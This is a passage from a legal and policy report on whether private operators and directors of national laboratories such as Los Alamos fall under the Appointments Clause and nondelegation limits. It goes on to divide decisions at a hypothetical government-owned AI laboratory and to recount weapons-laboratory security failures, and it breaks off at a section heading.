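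The distinction between an office and a contract goes back at least to *United States v. Maurice* (1823), in which the government sued to recover money from an Army "agent of fortifications". Chief Justice John Marshall, hearing the case as a circuit judge in Virginia, wrote that an office is an employment, but "it does not follow that every employment is an office". A person can agree by contract to perform a service without becoming an officer, whereas the duties of an office continue when the person changes. The agent's duties would continue in this way, so Marshall held that the position was an office. He also held that the appointment was invalid because the cabinet member who made it lacked the authority, but that the government could still sue for its money.

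In *Hartwell*, the Supreme Court added that a government contract is by nature short-lived and specific, and that neither side may depart from its terms without the other's consent. A management-and-operating contract fits this description poorly, because it is long-running and broad, and the government can add requirements without the contractor's consent.

The Office of Legal Counsel has given two different reasons why the Appointments Clause does not cover contractors. In 1996 it reasoned that they are outside the government. An officer, it wrote, must hold a position of employment within the federal government that carries significant authority. Giving a private person duties under federal law, "even significant ones", therefore did not by itself raise a problem under the Clause. The Office used this reasoning to approve binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator can decide a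 dispute against the government. It accepted that arbitrators exercise significant authority, but they are private people whom the parties hire for a single case.

By 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel thought this reasoning was wrong. It now held that contractors were not automatically exempt, and that whether they had to be appointed as officers depended on the power they held. Someone who sells coal to the government or prints its reports has none of its sovereign power, which is roughly the power to bind the public or the government by law. The Office found the same idea in an 1806 debate, when the House of Representatives overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to treat contractors as officers and bar them from sitting in the House. One member, William Findley, argued that an officer must "possess some power, to be exercised on behalf of the Government", which a mere contractor does not.

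Many contractors help the government with its sovereign functions, for example by giving advice. The Office explained that their work usually has no legal effect on anyone until an official approves it. Short-term contractors also fail the continuity test, even if they briefly hold real power. But the Office concluded that in the rare case where a contractor held sovereign power on a continuing basis, the contractor held an office and needed a constitutional appointment.

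As an extreme example, the Office said that Congress could not hire a contractor to supervise the Justice Department and then claim that the Clause did not apply because no law had created an "office" of Attorney General. The Clause would apply because the contractor would be doing the Attorney General's job.

The 1996 and 2007 approaches give the same answer for most contractors. They differ for a private person with lasting power to make binding decisions under federal law. That person is an officer under the 2007 reasoning, but under the 1996 reasoning is not an officer and is subject to other constitutional rules.

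In 2025 the Office argued that there was "less disagreement than first appears" between its 1996 and 2007 opinions. It noted that in 1996 it had not let Congress place people outside the government just by labelling them that way. It had used *Lebron* to look at how an organisation actually worked, and had warned that Congress could not avoid the Clause by setting up a corporation. In 2007 it had also approved of using *Lebron*. The Office said that it had used "sovereign power" in the 2007 opinion as another way of describing significant authority, and had not meant that everyone with a little government power was an officer.

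This account makes the two opinions sound closer than they were. In 2007 the Office called the 1996 conclusion an error and said that a person need not be a federal employee to be an officer. In 2019 it described the two opinions as disagreeing. The 2025 test keeps the main idea from 1996, that someone outside the government is not an officer however much power they have. It also keeps the 2007 opinion's concern about evasion, because a contractor's job can still count as part of the government if it functions that way.

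The Office did not withdraw the Justice Department example in 2025, and a footnote cites the pages where it appears. A contractor running the department would presumably hold a government position whatever the contract said. But an existing private company in that role would not meet *Lebron*'s two conditions, because the government would not have created it and would have no right to appoint its directors. The Office has not said what test should replace those conditions.

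## Whether a laboratory director holds an office established by law

No court appears to have decided whether the director of a contractor-operated laboratory is an officer of the United States. The Office of Legal Counsel limited its 2007 opinion to general principles and a few examples, which did not include laboratory directors. Under current law, the director of Los Alamos is probably not an officer, because the director works for a private company and has no power to make decisions that legally bind the public. But some of the usual reasons for this conclusion are weaker than they look.

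### A continuing job with private pay

Los Alamos has had a director since 1943, and each new director takes over the same duties, so the post meets the requirement of a continuing position. The Office of Legal Counsel has warned that Congress could not avoid the Appointments Clause by letting a long-standing position expire and then renewing it, and gave the example of an Attorney General whose post Congress reauthorised every year. Triad could argue that the director's post is not continuing because its contract will expire, but a change of operator is similar to the renewal in that example, because the laboratory and its mission stay the same.

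Triad employs the director and pays the salary, which the government reimburses. This arrangement counts only slightly against officer status. The Office concluded in 2007 that an officer needs neither a federal salary nor an oath, and in the 1790s most federal officers lived on fees. In 2025 the Office reaffirmed its view on pay, but noted that the Supreme Court still treats a salary set by statute as relevant.

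How the director is chosen cannot settle the question either, because if only people appointed as the Appointments Clause requires counted as officers, the government could escape the Clause by ignoring it. The contracting officer's approval of Triad's choice is evidence of federal control, but it would not be a valid appointment if the director were an officer.

### *United States v. New Mexico*

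It is harder to show that the post is part of the federal government. The closest Supreme Court case, *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), was about state taxes. New Mexico taxed businesses on their receipts and on their use of property from outside the state. It tried to collect from three companies:

- Sandia Corporation, the AT&T subsidiary that ran Sandia
- the Zia Company, which handled maintenance and related work at Los Alamos
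- Los Alamos Constructors, a Zia subsidiary that did construction and repairs there.

The federal government sued in 1975, arguing that most of the companies' spending was immune because a state may not tax the United States. The trial court agreed, but an appeals court did not, and the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for New Mexico.

The Court held that a contractor shares the government's immunity only if the two "cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities", at least for the activity the state is taxing. The Court did not think it was enough that, as the government pointed out, the government owned everything the companies bought and the companies paid their bills from an account of federal money. The companies were privately owned, federal officials did not run their daily operations, and their interests only partly matched the government's. Sandia's parent company, for instance,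 received free licences for communications-related inventions from the laboratory. The Court concluded that the contractors, unlike federal employees, were not "constituent parts" of the government.

The government's own conduct weakened its case. It had denied responsibility for harm caused by the companies' employees and maintained that those employees could not bring labour grievances against it. Two years into the lawsuit, it amended the contracts to describe the companies as its agents for certain purposes. The Court saw this as an obvious attempt to strengthen the government's position. The Court also observed that the government had avoided using its own employees or formally making the companies its agents because it wanted industry's expertise without burdensome federal purchasing rules.

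The decision helps Triad because it concerned the same type of contract and treated the operator as separate from the government. But the Court kept tax immunity narrow to protect the states' power to raise revenue, and it left Congress free to widen that immunity. Neither consideration applies to appointments. Congress cannot waive the Appointments Clause, and a narrow reading of "government" would leave more federal power outside the Clause. The Court also tied its test to the taxed activity, so a company that is independent when it buys equipment might not be independent in everything it does. The case concerned companies' taxes, and the Court did not consider their directors' powers.

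*Lebron*, the 1995 Amtrak case, is therefore better authority on appointments. It also favours Triad, which meets neither of its two conditions.

Critics of the current arrangement could cite the Office of Legal Counsel's 2025 reasoning about state officials. The Office reasoned that federal law can give a state official some federal authority without an appointment under the Appointments Clause, unless the role makes the official's job primarily federal. A laboratory director's job is almost entirely federal. But the Office has not applied this reasoning to private employees, and a court would have to extend it to cover the director Triad employs at Los Alamos.

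### Federal money and significant authority

The director is probably not an officer, mainly because the director cannot issue regulations, grant licences or sue on behalf of the United States. These powers are the clearest examples of significant authority.

The director oversees a great deal of public money. In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel listed spending public funds and making contracts for the nation's supplies among the powers that belong to officers. The duties of the office in *Maurice* included paying out Army money, and Triad pays its suppliers with federal money. The amended contracts in *New Mexico* even authorised Sandia and Zia to "pledge the credit of the United States".

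Triad could answer, as the Court reasoned in the same case, that Sandia and Zia bought goods in their own names, were presumably liable to the sellers and did not need approval for every purchase. On this view, a director who signs a subcontract commits the company, and the government pays under its separate contract with the company. The Office has also suggested that managing government property can be an ordinary owner's task, which does not involve sovereign power.

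This answer is reasonable, but the same freedom to make purchases that helped show the companies were separate from the government also means that private managers make real decisions about how to spend federal money. Whether those decisions are significant enough to make someone an officer remains unsettled.

### What Congress requires of laboratory heads

Congress has assigned some duties specifically to the directors of the three weapons laboratories. The most important are in section 2525 of title 50 of the US Code, *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*. Each year the "head of each national security laboratory" must assess the safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness of every type of nuclear weapon for which that person is directly responsible. The only other person with this duty is the commander of United States Strategic Command, which is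 responsible for the country's nuclear forces.

The process has several steps:

1. The laboratory head sets up at least one "red team", which must include experts from both of the other weapons laboratories.
2. The red team challenges the assessment and gives the head its findings and recommendations.
3. By 1 December, the head reports to the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments.
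4. The assessments then go to the President and Congress.

The report must include the head's "determination" on whether underground nuclear tests are necessary to resolve any problem. If they are, the head must identify the tests and explain why no alternative would work. The head must also judge whether the country is ready to carry them out, and whether the laboratory's scientific tools are good enough for the assessment.

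Section 2533 of the US Code, *Reports on critical difficulties at national security laboratories*, also requires the heads of the laboratories and the weapons production plants to report critical difficulties. Their reports are passed on by the NNSA Administrator and are included in the annual stockpile assessment.

These duties make a director look like a federal official, and section 2525 uses the word "official" for both the laboratory heads and the military commander. But if Congress cannot remove a post from the government by labeling it, a label probably cannot make a post part of the government either.

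Triad's best response is that giving advice and writing reports are not significant authority, as *Buckley* held for gathering and publishing information. The Office of Legal Counsel applied the same principle to presidential advisers, who may have great practical influence over agencies as long as they have no legal power over them. In a 1918 opinion, the Attorney General distinguished an officer, who performs a function of government, from an employee, who only helps another person perform it.

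That response is correct for section 2525. A director who concludes that a nuclear test is necessary has not authorised one, and the section refers to tests "if directed by the President". A finding that a warhead is unreliable does not remove it from the stockpile. The President might find such a conclusion very hard to ignore, but could legally do so.

*Freytag* supports a possible counterargument, because the special trial judges in that case were officers even though they did not have the final say. But they could enforce their orders against the parties, whereas a director's assessment does not require anyone outside the laboratory to do anything.

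The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, weighs the importance of the matter, the official's discretion and the finality of the decision, under a test it set out in the tax case *Tucker v. Commissioner* (2012). A laboratory director has plenty of discretion over a matter of the highest importance, but others make the final decision. In *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987), the same court allowed a staff member without a constitutional appointment to design and carry out a round of layoffs because a properly appointed official had the final say.

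Section 2533 also appears to require only reporting, so it adds little. The two sections would matter much more under the test that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch proposed in *Lucia*, because the yearly assessment is an ongoing statutory duty. Even their test covers only federal officials, so Triad could still argue that the director is not one.

### The dispute over "established by Law"

The Appointments Clause refers to offices "which shall be established by Law". According to the Congressional Research Service, a post usually meets this standard when a statute sets its duties, salary and method of appointment. Sections 2525 and 2533 give laboratory heads some duties, but refer to the post as one that already exists. The contract sets the director's salary and the method of selection.

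Lower courts disagree about how specific a statute must be to establish an office. Some have accepted posts created by regulation, where a statute let the head of an agency appoint staff or make the necessary rules. Others have suggested that a statute must name or describe the post. Even the stricter approach might leave room to argue that a laboratory director holds such an office, because section 2525 names the head of the laboratory.

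A deeper disagreement concerns what follows when no law has established a post. One view is that its holder cannot be an officer, so the Clause does not apply. The other is that only Congress can create offices, so a powerful post without a basis in law is itself unconstitutional. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, took the second view in a 2025 brief, which it summarises in *J. Doe 4 v. Musk*. It argued that "by Law" refers to the process of passing legislation. It also pointed to the history behind the Clause. British monarchs had both created and filled offices, and the Declaration of Independence complained that the King had "erected a multitude of New Offices".

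Justice Thomas made a similar argument in 2024 in *Trump v. United States*, a case about whether a former president could be prosecuted for official acts. In a separate opinion that no other justice joined, Thomas wrote that the President "cannot create offices at his pleasure".

In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel took a functional approach. It would look at the powers that the law gives a position and whether they continue, and would not require Congress to have formally created an "office". It found support in *Maurice*, where the agent's position rested on Army regulations that Congress had approved. In 2025 it declined to discuss the phrase "established by law" further because the Supreme Court had barely addressed it since 2007.

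The D.C. Circuit also had doubts about a strict reading in *Tucker*, a case about IRS appeals staff. The court wrote that it would be "anomalous" to exempt people with significant authority merely because nobody had formally created their positions, but it did not need to decide the question.

The functional approach is more convincing, because under the strict one a government benefits from not asking Congress. Under the functional approach, Triad cannot rely only on the fact that a contract created the director's job, but not every important contract job is an office. The Office said that a position must carry some continuing legal authority of its own, and cannot exist simply to assist someone who has that authority. The director's statutory reports do not meet this standard.

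Under Justice Thomas's view, if a director ever gained significant authority, the government would need a statute creating the office as well as a proper appointment. Congress has allowed operating contracts since 1946, but permission to hire a company to run a laboratory does not clearly create an office of laboratory director.

### The litigation over Elon Musk and DOGE

Lawsuits over Elon Musk's role in government have tested the argument that the Appointments Clause does not apply to someone who holds no office established by law. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order. Musk, who had not been confirmed by the Senate, led its efforts to cut federal spending and staff. Several groups sued, arguing that he had the power of a principal officer.

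In one of the Washington cases, *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused on 27 May 2025 to dismiss an Appointments Clause claim brought by New Mexico and other states. The states dropped their case that December, as the Oregon Department of Justice records in *DOGE Musk Appointment/authority*. A group of non-profit organisations continued a parallel case.

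In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Columbia, again under the name *State of New Mexico v. Musk*, let the non-profits' claim go ahead too. Musk had left the government by then, so the claim now runs against whoever leads DOGE. The government argued that the head of DOGE held no office established by law and had only informal influence. The court rejected what it called the "extraordinary argument" that a person with immense power could avoid the Clause because the office was created unlawfully. Citing *Tucker* and Justice Thomas, it reasoned that courts have more reason to apply the Clause when a president creates a major office without Congress and fills it without the Senate. It dismissed several of the non-profits' other claims, including one under the separation of powers.

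A Maryland case concerns the closure of the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which managed foreign aid. In March 2025 a district judge found that Musk had enough independent authority to need Senate confirmation, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, soon suspended that ruling. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum wrote that "unconventional does not necessarily equal unconstitutional" (The Hill, *Appeals court enables Musk to resume cuts at USAID*, 2025). The district court still allowed most of the case to proceed that August.

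The Maryland plaintiffs then wanted to question Musk and two former officials under oath. On 4 March 2026 the Fourth Circuit temporarily blocked this by two votes to one (Bloomberg Government, *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight*, 2026). At the start of May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the courts had still not resolved whether the Clause covers someone in Musk's position.

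The rulings that let these cases continue are preliminary, made at a stage when a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. Musk's position was also very different from a laboratory director's. He was a temporary government employee who, the plaintiffs say, ordered agencies to cancel grants and dismiss workers, while a laboratory director works for a contractor and sends findings to officials who can reject them. The rulings do weaken one possible defence for Triad, that a post not established by statute can never be an office.

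### What would bring the post under the Clause

The director of Los Alamos is outside the Appointments Clause mainly because Triad is a private company that the government did not create, and because the director's findings have no legal force unless an official acts on them. If either of these facts were different, the Clause could apply.

If Congress barred any new warhead from entering the stockpile until a laboratory director certified it, the director's decision would bind the government. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2007 reasoning, the director would then need a constitutional appointment, but under its 2025 test, the director would need one only if the post also counted as part of the government. The same difference would arise if Congress let a director license other organisations or make rules for them, for example on who may train powerful AI models.

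The government could also replace Triad with a federal corporation and keep permanent control of its board. That would probably make the director's post part of the government under *Lebron*. The director would still need significant authority to be an officer, and the present duty to assess and report would probably not be enough. Making the director a federal employee would also bring the post into the government, but it would probably not make the director an officer unless the courts adopted the test that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch prefer.

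Private operation could continue even if a court ruled that directors are officers. The directors would probably be inferior officers, because the Secretary of Energy and the NNSA Administrator supervise their work. Congress could therefore authorise the Secretary to appoint them, and the operator could probably still recommend candidates. Congress could also remove whatever powers had made the directors officers.

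The larger change would be that the Secretary could dismiss a director directly, without going through the contract. The power to appoint usually includes the power to remove, as the Office of Legal Counsel concluded about Amtrak's board in 2003. At Los Alamos, the director is also Triad's president, and would hold a federal office while answering to a private board unless Triad separated the two jobs.

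## What a private operator may decide and what the government must keep

Even if a laboratory director need not be a federal officer, the private nondelegation doctrine requires the operator to remain subordinate to a federal agency. Within that limit, according to the Office of Legal Counsel, Congress may give a private body "even significant and continuing responsibilities". Procurement rules also list tasks that agencies may not contract out at all.

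### The private nondelegation cases

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they regulated.

Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices to a federal agency, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court found this arrangement "unquestionably valid" in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards would "function subordinately" to the agency. The boards still consisted of coal companies with money at stake, but their proposals now had no effect until the agency acted.

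The Supreme Court's 2015 Amtrak case left open how far a private company may share in writing rules. A 2008 law had Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration jointly set performance standards, which helped determine when another agency would investigate freight railways for delaying passenger trains. The freight railways sued. According to the Congressional Research Service, the D.C. Circuit ruled for them on the ground that Congress cannot delegate regulatory authority to a private entity. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside because it considered Amtrak part of the government, so it did not decide whether a private company could have helped set the standards.

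The case then returned to the D.C. Circuit, which held in 2016 that letting a self-interested company regulate its competitors violated due process, even if the company was part of the government. In 2018 the court removed a provision that could have forced the railroad agency into arbitration with Amtrak, and left the rest of the scheme in place. Turning an operator into a federal corporation would therefore not settle every objection to giving it power over its rivals.

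In the most recent case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court (2025) upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets every quarter. A private non-profit company, the Administrator, estimates the fund's costs and adds up the companies' expected revenues, and the FCC uses these figures to calculate the rate. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the Administrator was effectively setting the rate.

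The Court disagreed, because the FCC appoints the Administrator's board, approves its budget and hears appeals against its decisions. The Administrator may not make policy and must ask the FCC for guidance when a rule is unclear. Most importantly, the FCC can revise the estimates before they affect anyone. The Court concluded that a private body's recommendations are lawful if they cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the decision but questioned whether the Constitution supports a separate private nondelegation doctrine.

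Triad, the operator of Los Alamos, fits comfortably within these cases. The government does not appoint its board, but the Court did not rely on that power in *Adkins*. NNSA controls Triad's budget, can add requirements to its contract and can order it to stop work. Triad also does not regulate anyone else. The doctrine would matter much more if an operator's decisions bound other companies or the public.

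### Tasks that agencies may not contract out

An inherently governmental function is a task that procurement rules reserve for federal employees. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) gives a long list of examples, including:

- commanding military forces
- conducting foreign relations
- deciding agency policy and the priorities in budget requests
- approving federal licences and inspections
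- deciding which government property to dispose of, and on what terms
- accepting or rejecting a contractor's products.

The regulation also lists work that contractors may usually do but that can come close to being inherently governmental, such as helping to develop regulations, conducting inspections and evaluating other contractors. Whether it does depends largely on how the agency uses the work. Before seeking bids, an agency must state in writing that the contract includes no inherently governmental functions. In doing so, it should pay particular attention to how much the circumstances restrict officials' discretion and accountability.

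The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) treats a task that is not on its list of inherently governmental functions as inherently governmental if the task by its nature exercises the government's sovereign powers, or if it gives a contractor the discretion to commit the government to a course of action. Contractors may perform "critical functions", which an agency needs in order to "maintain control of its mission and operations" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, 2014), but the agency must keep enough capable staff of its own to stay in control.

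The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.603 Limitations* (2026) bars agencies from using management-and-operating contracts for regulatory powers, basic government policy or the supervision of federal staff. But under the same section, the agency head's authorisation is sufficient proof that the contract complies. A rival company or a member of the public would therefore struggle to overturn an operating contract by arguing that it gave the contractor too much authority.

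The rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, known as the *FAR Overhaul*, has not changed this division much. It keeps the list in plainer words and requires agency heads to ensure "effective official control" over contractors' work. The government proposed in 2026 to make the new text permanent and took comments until 23 July, according to the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy.

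### Starting a nuclear facility and handing over a weapon

Before a new nuclear facility can start work at a weapons laboratory, the operator analyses what could go wrong and writes the safety documents, which federal officials must approve. The operator also trains the staff and tests the equipment. Under the Department of Energy's order on start-up, it then reviews its own readiness and declares itself ready. A federal team does a separate review, and a federal official authorises the start.

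The operator needs permission to start work but can stop without it. This favours caution, but the official who authorises the start still relies heavily on documents the operator wrote.

Contractors also do most of the physical work on nuclear weapons. At the Pantex plant in Texas, the operator's employees assemble and dismantle warheads, but they do not decide who receives them. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the President directs the delivery of weapons to the Defense Department. NNSA's federal agents drive the weapons between sites.

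The Department of Energy gives the operator broad technical freedom before a hazardous step but keeps the authority to approve that step. When a weapon leaves the department's control, the operator only carries out instructions.

### Seven decisions at an AI laboratory

Suppose the government owned a large data centre and the models trained there, and hired an AI company to run the laboratory under a management-and-operating contract. No court has ruled on how to divide decisions between the government and the contractor at such a laboratory, so the answers below are inferred from the nondelegation cases, the procurement rules and nuclear practice.

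| Decision | Operator's role | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a training method | Decide | Operator, within federal requirements |
| Starting a very large training run | Recommend | Department of Energy |
| Certifying a model as safe | Recommend | Federal official |
| Releasing a model to the public | Recommend | Department of Energy |
| Giving a model to the military | Carry out | President or an authorised official |
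| Transferring model weights to an ally | Carry out | President or an authorised official |
| Setting binding rules for other companies | Recommend | Agency with authority from Congress |

The operator should choose the training method, including what data to use and how to reward good answers, because the government would be hiring it for this judgement and these choices do not bind anyone outside the laboratory. But the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* requires an operating contract to let the government take part in technical and managerial decisions when necessary. The department could, for example, forbid a training method that made a model harder to monitor.

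Neither the Constitution nor the procurement rules clearly require federal approval of each training run, because training a model is not in itself an exercise of government power. The reasons for requiring approval of very large runs are practical. Such a run could use up much of the laboratory's yearly budget, and it could produce a model with dangerous abilities before anyone had tested it. The department could set a threshold, based on computing power or expected abilities, and let the operator start smaller runs without approval. As in a nuclear facility, the operator should be able to stop any run without asking.

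**Certifying a model as safe.** The operator could test a model and sign a report on the results, much as laboratory directors report on nuclear weapons each year. But if the law required a safety certificate before the model could be used or released, a federal official should issue it. Approving licences and accepting a contractor's products are both inherently governmental functions, and an operator that issued the certificate would be judging its own work. Issuing a binding certificate could also make the laboratory's director a federal officer. The department could hire another laboratory to repeat the tests, as long as a federal official made the final decision.

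A federal official should decide whether to publish the weights of a government-owned model, because publishing them would give away government property and nobody could reliably recall the copies. Offering access through a website lets the government keep the weights, but whether the public should have access is still a question of agency policy. The procurement rules let contractors dispose of property under conditions that an agency has set in advance. The department could similarly let the operator release routine updates that pass agreed tests.

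This answer assumes that the government owns the weights, but it might not, as at Fermilab. If the operator owned them, the rule on government property would not apply, and the department would need a contract term or a law to control their release.

The government would decide whether the armed forces should have a model. The operator could prepare the model, install it and warn officials about its known faults. A company that sells its own model can refuse a customer or set conditions, but the operator of a government-owned laboratory would have no product of its own to withhold. The operator's employees could still resign, as Robert Bacher was prepared to do at Los Alamos in 1943.

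Transferring model weights to an ally is the clearest case for federal control, because it involves foreign relations and government property. An ally that later became unfriendly could also keep its copy. The United States shares nuclear weapons information with Britain under a 1958 agreement between the two governments, and the laboratories work within it. An AI operator could similarly advise on whether an ally could protect the weights, and then send them if the government told it to.

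**Setting binding rules for other companies.** An operator that could write rules for its competitors would be in much the same position as the coal producers in *Carter Coal*. The rules for operating contracts also prohibit operators from doing this. Under *Adkins*, the operator could constitutionally propose rules to an agency, even if it stood to gain from them. But the agency would have good reason to be wary, because a company that runs the government's laboratory and also sells its own models could recommend standards that only its own models were likely to meet.

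Some of these limits are much firmer than others. Congress would invite a serious constitutional challenge if it let the operator make rules for its rivals. But the department could probably let the operator start very large training runs without approval, if officials accepted the risk.

### When only the operator understands the system

Federal approval could become a formality if only the operator's staff understood a model. An official might then have no real basis for rejecting their advice, and the operator would in effect make the decision.

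This objection is weak as a constitutional argument after *Consumers' Research*. The challengers in that case complained that the FCC was "rubber-stamping" the Administrator's figures. The Supreme Court replied that whether the arrangement is lawful does not depend on how often an agency rejects advice. It added that a low number of rejections is hard to interpret. The FCC might not have been paying attention, but former commissioners said the Administrator discussed its figures informally with the agency before submitting them. The FCC's rules also left the Administrator little room for judgement, so there may have been little to dispute.

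That last point could help someone challenging an AI laboratory. The Administrator added up revenues and estimated costs under detailed rules, but there is no comparable formula for deciding whether a new AI model is safe. A court might therefore look more closely at an official who approved an operator's safety findings without understanding them. However, the Court stated its rule broadly, and a challenger would probably lose if the official had a genuine legal power to refuse.

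The objection is much stronger as a criticism of how the laboratory would work in practice, because an approval can be lawful and still provide no protection. The procurement rules partly address this problem by requiring agencies to consider whether a contractor's work restricts officials' discretion, but outsiders have little means of enforcing that requirement against an operating contract.

Officials can arguably oversee a model without understanding it as well as the people who built it, provided they know enough to ask for the right tests, recognise a poor answer and refuse permission when the evidence is inadequate. The department could give them direct access to the model and enough computing power to run their own tests. It could also bring in experts from other laboratories, as the law already requires for the yearly weapons assessments, and require written approval for each major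 step so that an official's silence never counted as consent.

The government needs its own technical staff to carry out the functions it keeps. In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission had about one employee for every 18 contractor workers. At that ratio, an AI laboratory with 4,000 staff would need roughly 220 federal employees. If 100 of them were AI specialists at $1 million a year each, they would cost $100 million a year, about 2 per cent of what the National Nuclear Security Administration added to the Los Alamos contract in the 2025 fiscal year.

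The government could afford that, but it might not be able to hire the specialists. Ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI researchers can earn, so Congress would probably have to authorise higher pay. Specialists would also have to be willing to check other people's models instead of building their own.

NNSA already uses contractors to support its own federal staff. *Support Service Contracts* (2019), by Congress's audit office, GAO, warned that the agency might not be managing the risk of these contractors performing inherently governmental functions. NNSA committed about $193 million to such contracts in the 2018 fiscal year, nearly 40 per cent more than in 2010 by GAO's calculation. An AI programme that staffed its oversight office in the same way could end up with contractors checking other contractors, and few federal employees able to judge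 between them.

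## Security at the weapons laboratories

### How the laboratories protect secrets

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. To see it, an employee must have a security clearance and a "need to know". The Department of Energy, not the operator, decides who gets a clearance. The department divides weapons data into compartments, so a specialist in one part of a warhead does not automatically see the rest.

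Physical defences get stricter towards the centre of a site. Guards check badges at the outer boundary, while armed patrols, cameras and fences with sensors surround the stores of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Classified computer networks have no connection to the internet, a separation known as an air gap. Staff must keep an inventory of the most sensitive removable disks and drives.

Federal inspectors test these defences, sometimes with mock attacks. Since 1999 the Department of Energy has also been able to fine operators that break its rules on classified information. Its enforcement office can settle a case instead, as it did in August 2025 with Honeywell, which runs the Kansas City plant that makes non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons. According to the department's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025), classified information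 had reached people who lacked the right clearance or a need to know.

### Klaus Fuchs and Wen Ho Lee

Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging known spy at Los Alamos, was a German-born physicist and British citizen who arrived in 1944 with the British mission to the Manhattan Project. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Army had accepted British officials' word that he could be trusted. The University of California, which operated the laboratory, did not employ him and had no part in the decision. Oppenheimer had persuaded the Army to let scientists at the laboratory discuss the whole project, which helped them work faster but gave Fuchs access to more secrets. He confessed in 1950, after the first Soviet bomb test.

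Wen Ho Lee, by contrast, was a University employee. In 1999 federal investigators suspected him of giving warhead secrets to China, and the University dismissed him. Investigators then found that he had copied weapons simulation codes from the classified network to an unclassified one and then to portable tapes, some of which they never recovered. Prosecutors brought 59 charges but never accused him of passing secrets to China. After nine months in jail, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. The judge and President Clinton apologised for his treatment, according to Fox News.

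The laboratory had failed to stop an authorised user from moving some of its most valuable files to a less secure network, and the government had built an espionage case that it could not prove.

### The Rudman report and the creation of NNSA

In March 1999, as the Lee case became public, Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) to review security at the weapons laboratories. The panel, led by former senator Warren Rudman, interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. It concluded that the Department of Energy did excellent science but had the worst record on secrecy that panel members had ever seen.

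The panel was impressed by the laboratories' fences, guards and weapons. The laboratories may even have had too many guns, since an earlier federal audit had counted more than four for every armed officer at Los Alamos. They were weaker at handling people and information. Background checks could take years, and tens of thousands of cases were waiting. Poor document controls had periodically led to thousands of classified papers being declared lost. Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, yearly foreign visits to key weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900, and visits from countries the government considered sensitive more than tripled, to over 1,600. A spy could probably have applied for a pass, entered and talked to staff. Nextgov/FCW's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999) quotes the panel as saying that the laboratories' computer networks were "riddled with vulnerabilities".

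The panel blamed both the laboratories and the department. Many scientists resented rules made by administrators who did not understand their work. Sandia answered to nine security offices in the department, and when the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, the usual answer was "It depends". The department had had nine secretaries in 22 years, so staff who disliked a reform could wait for the next secretary. It had also cut security spending by about a third over a decade in which the threat grew. A 1998 federal review had found that the department had no adequate way, short of ending a contract, to reward or punish an operator for its everyday security.

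The panel was less certain about how much China or anyone else had stolen. It found that in most cases the evidence supported "plausible inferences" about espionage but did not prove it, and it criticised politicians for exaggerating the damage as well as for dismissing it.

In 1999 the Rudman panel proposed moving the weapons work into either a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy or a fully independent one. Congress chose the first option and created the National Nuclear Security Administration later that year. The change gave the laboratories a clearer line of command, but the panel had warned that reorganisation alone would almost certainly not be enough, because security depended mainly on the attitudes of laboratory staff.

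### Missing drives and disks

In early May 2000, two months after NNSA opened, Los Alamos staff discovered that two hard drives holding nuclear weapons data were missing from a vault. A wildfire was approaching the laboratory at the time, and staff did not tell the Department of Energy about the missing drives for about three weeks. The laboratory was still searching in June, and the drives turned up behind a copying machine.

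In July 2004 the laboratory reported that two classified disks had disappeared. In the same month a laser injured a student intern, and the director, Peter Nanos, halted work. Much of the laboratory stayed shut for the rest of the year. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed, although staff had created inventory entries and barcodes for them. The department still found severe weaknesses in security.

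The Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* reported estimates of the shutdown's cost as high as $370 million, although the congressional audit office doubted that anyone could calculate the total from the laboratory's records. Los Alamos later cut the number of removable disks and kept more of them in central libraries. The department had already decided to open the University's contract to competition, and in June 2006 a company that included the University and the engineering firm Bechtel took over.

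Four months later, police on an unrelated call to a trailer home in Los Alamos found classified papers and a memory stick belonging to an archivist who worked for a subcontractor and had been scanning old weapons documents. She had printed some pages and copied others through a computer port that the laboratory should have blocked. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The department proposed fines of $3 million for the University, which had run the laboratory when many of the weaknesses arose, and $300,000 for the new operator. In January 2007, the Energy Secretary also asked Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, to resign.

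The new operator had inherited the laboratory's staff, computers and subcontractors. A competition for the contract could replace the managers in a few months, but the habits and equipment that had led to the breach took longer to change.

### The break-in at Y-12

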